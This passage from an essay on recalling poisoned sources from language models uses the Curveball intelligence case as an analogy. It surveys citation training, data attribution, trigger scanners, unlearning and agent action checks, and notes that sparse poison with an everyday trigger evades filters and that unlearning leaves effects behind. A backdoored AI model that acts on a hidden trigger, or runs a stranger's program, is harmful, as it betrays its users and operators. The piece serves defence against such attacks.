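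In 2002 the British told the CIA that they were not convinced Curveball was wholly reliable, and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. A German official gave a senior CIA officer a similar warning that autumn. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the vehicles took, but some analysts explained the wall as an Iraqi trick. The CIA did not get to question him until March 2004, when he could not explain the wall. It withdrew his reporting that May, more than a year after the invasion.

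The commission also described a second fabricator, whose case better illustrates how recalls fail. He came to the DIA through an Iraqi exile group and also reported on mobile plants. The agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. Nobody had withdrawn the original report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from him.

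American intelligence agencies now have common rules for recalling reports. ODNI lists a policy memorandum, 2020-200-1, on standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products. A recall also depends on analysts' citations, which show which conclusions rest on the withdrawn source. Even with those citations, a recall can't undo a decision already made.

### Tracing an answer back to a document

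A trained model contains no citations, so a developer who wants to withdraw the sailing blog must first find out what the model learned from it.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to cite the documents it learned from. They gave an identifier to each of 100,000 documents about imaginary people and continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to name a document after each answer, and tested it on the other half. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

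That result required putting the identifier after every sentence, which increased the training text by about 80%. Placing it once at the start or end of a document hardly worked, unless the model first recited the rest of the document. The test was also unusually simple, because each fact appeared in only one document, whereas a Pravda story on dozens of sites would have dozens of correct citations. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, but a recall would need identifiers on the doubtful ones.

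Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers. They found a way to place the identifier only once, at the end of each document, and added machine-written text that restates the facts in various forms. No one in either study planted documents to mislead the model.

The alternative is to train a model in the ordinary way and trace suspicious answers back to the training documents. Some methods compare how each document would change the model's weights with the change that would make a suspicious answer more likely, then rank the documents by how well the two match. In principle, this might even catch the indirect poison of Bouaziz and colleagues, which contains no trace of the secret but pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the secret would. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests such methods, partly by having them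 find corrupted facts that researchers added to a model's training examples. Those examples come from small post-training sets, and ranking billions of web pages for every suspicious answer would take vastly more computation.

### Finding an unknown trigger

If a developer suspects a backdoor, the trigger is the most useful thing to recover, because the developer could then search the corpus for it and train the model to ignore it. Souly and colleagues could train away their language-switching backdoor because they already knew the trigger.

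A Microsoft team led by Blake Bullwinkel published a scanner for detecting backdoors in models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Models with backdoors tend to memorise some of the poisoned text, so the scanner first gets the suspect model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments cause changes typical of a backdoor in the model's output and internal activity. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

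The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed chatbot. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response and the model has memorised enough of the poison to repeat it. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus might leave much less for it to find. A trigger made of everyday words is even harder to catch, because a developer who sees them may not find them suspicious. The scanner doesn't help with planted claims, because they have no trigger.

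### Unlearning, and how to tell whether it worked

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove the influence of chosen documents from a model without retraining it from scratch. Typically, the developer trains the model to predict those documents badly while keeping its performance on everything else. This could allow a developer to recall a source with much less computing than retraining, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several such methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025). The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning, even with a fairly generous amount of computing.

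A developer could also wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false facts about capital cities. They tested the models with direct questions and with a card game in which the same facts affected the best choice. For some facts, the models answered the direct question correctly, but their choices in the game still shifted towards the false answer.

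Their second case involved misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Even when models trained on the posts no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests, they still said that people had been arrested for arson. So besides asking the chatbot whether Varnholm freezes, a tester should ask it to plan a January voyage along that coast and check where the ship docks.

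Retraining without the source is the only sure way to remove its influence, and it is expensive. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour, repeating that training to remove one sailing blog would cost roughly $62 million.

A developer could reduce the retraining needed after a recall by putting all the doubtful sources in the last tenth of pretraining and saving a copy of the model just before that point. The developer could then restart from the saved copy and repeat only a tenth of the work. But text near the end of training may have more influence than the same text earlier on, so this arrangement might strengthen the claims it was meant to limit. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for planted text.

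Splitting the corpus among many models, as in the voting defence, would also reduce the compute needed to recall a source, because only one model would need retraining. But the models would be too weak to be useful.

### Which records would make a recall possible?

The DIA's failure with its second fabricator was one of record-keeping, and developers can avoid that kind much more cheaply than they can retrain a model. They would need to keep:

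- an identifier, web address and collection date for every document, including the copies that deduplication removed
- a list of the documents used in each training run, with their order and number of repetitions
- the original page behind every rewritten page or machine-written question
- saved copies of the model from several points in training
- a list of later models that learned from this model's output

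The last item matters because a chatbot's answers often become training data for the next chatbot. A planted claim can spread this way even after the developer has deleted the original page, much as Curveball's claims survived in reports that didn't make clear how much they relied on him.

At 16 bytes each, identifiers for all the pages in Dolma 3's deduplicated pool would fill about 155 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

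Suppose a developer with these records learns that investigators have exposed another 193 propaganda sites. A search shows how many of their pages were used to train the current model, what subjects they covered, and how often each page appeared. If the search finds only forty pages of football results, the developer can leave them out of the next model and do nothing else. If the sites supplied most of the text about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, the developer can test the model on that subject and screen its answers until a replacement is ready. Retraining immediately would make sense only if the danger were serious and no other safeguard could contain it.

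### Checking what an agent does

Hu and colleagues, who planted the backdoor in an agent, doubt that data checks alone can solve the problem. The attack needs so few poisoned documents that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them to stop it. Their most effective poison was also ordinary prose with an everyday trigger, so a filter has little to detect.

They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The agent has to issue a command to act, and the operator can see that command without knowing where the poison came from or which words set it off. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a separate program screen them.

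That works well against an agent that downloads and runs a stranger's program, because few ordinary tasks require it. It would work less well against a coding agent that slips a subtle security flaw into a program, since the agent is supposed to write code. It doesn't help against a chatbot that tells a ship's captain that Varnholm is open in January, because only the captain acts.
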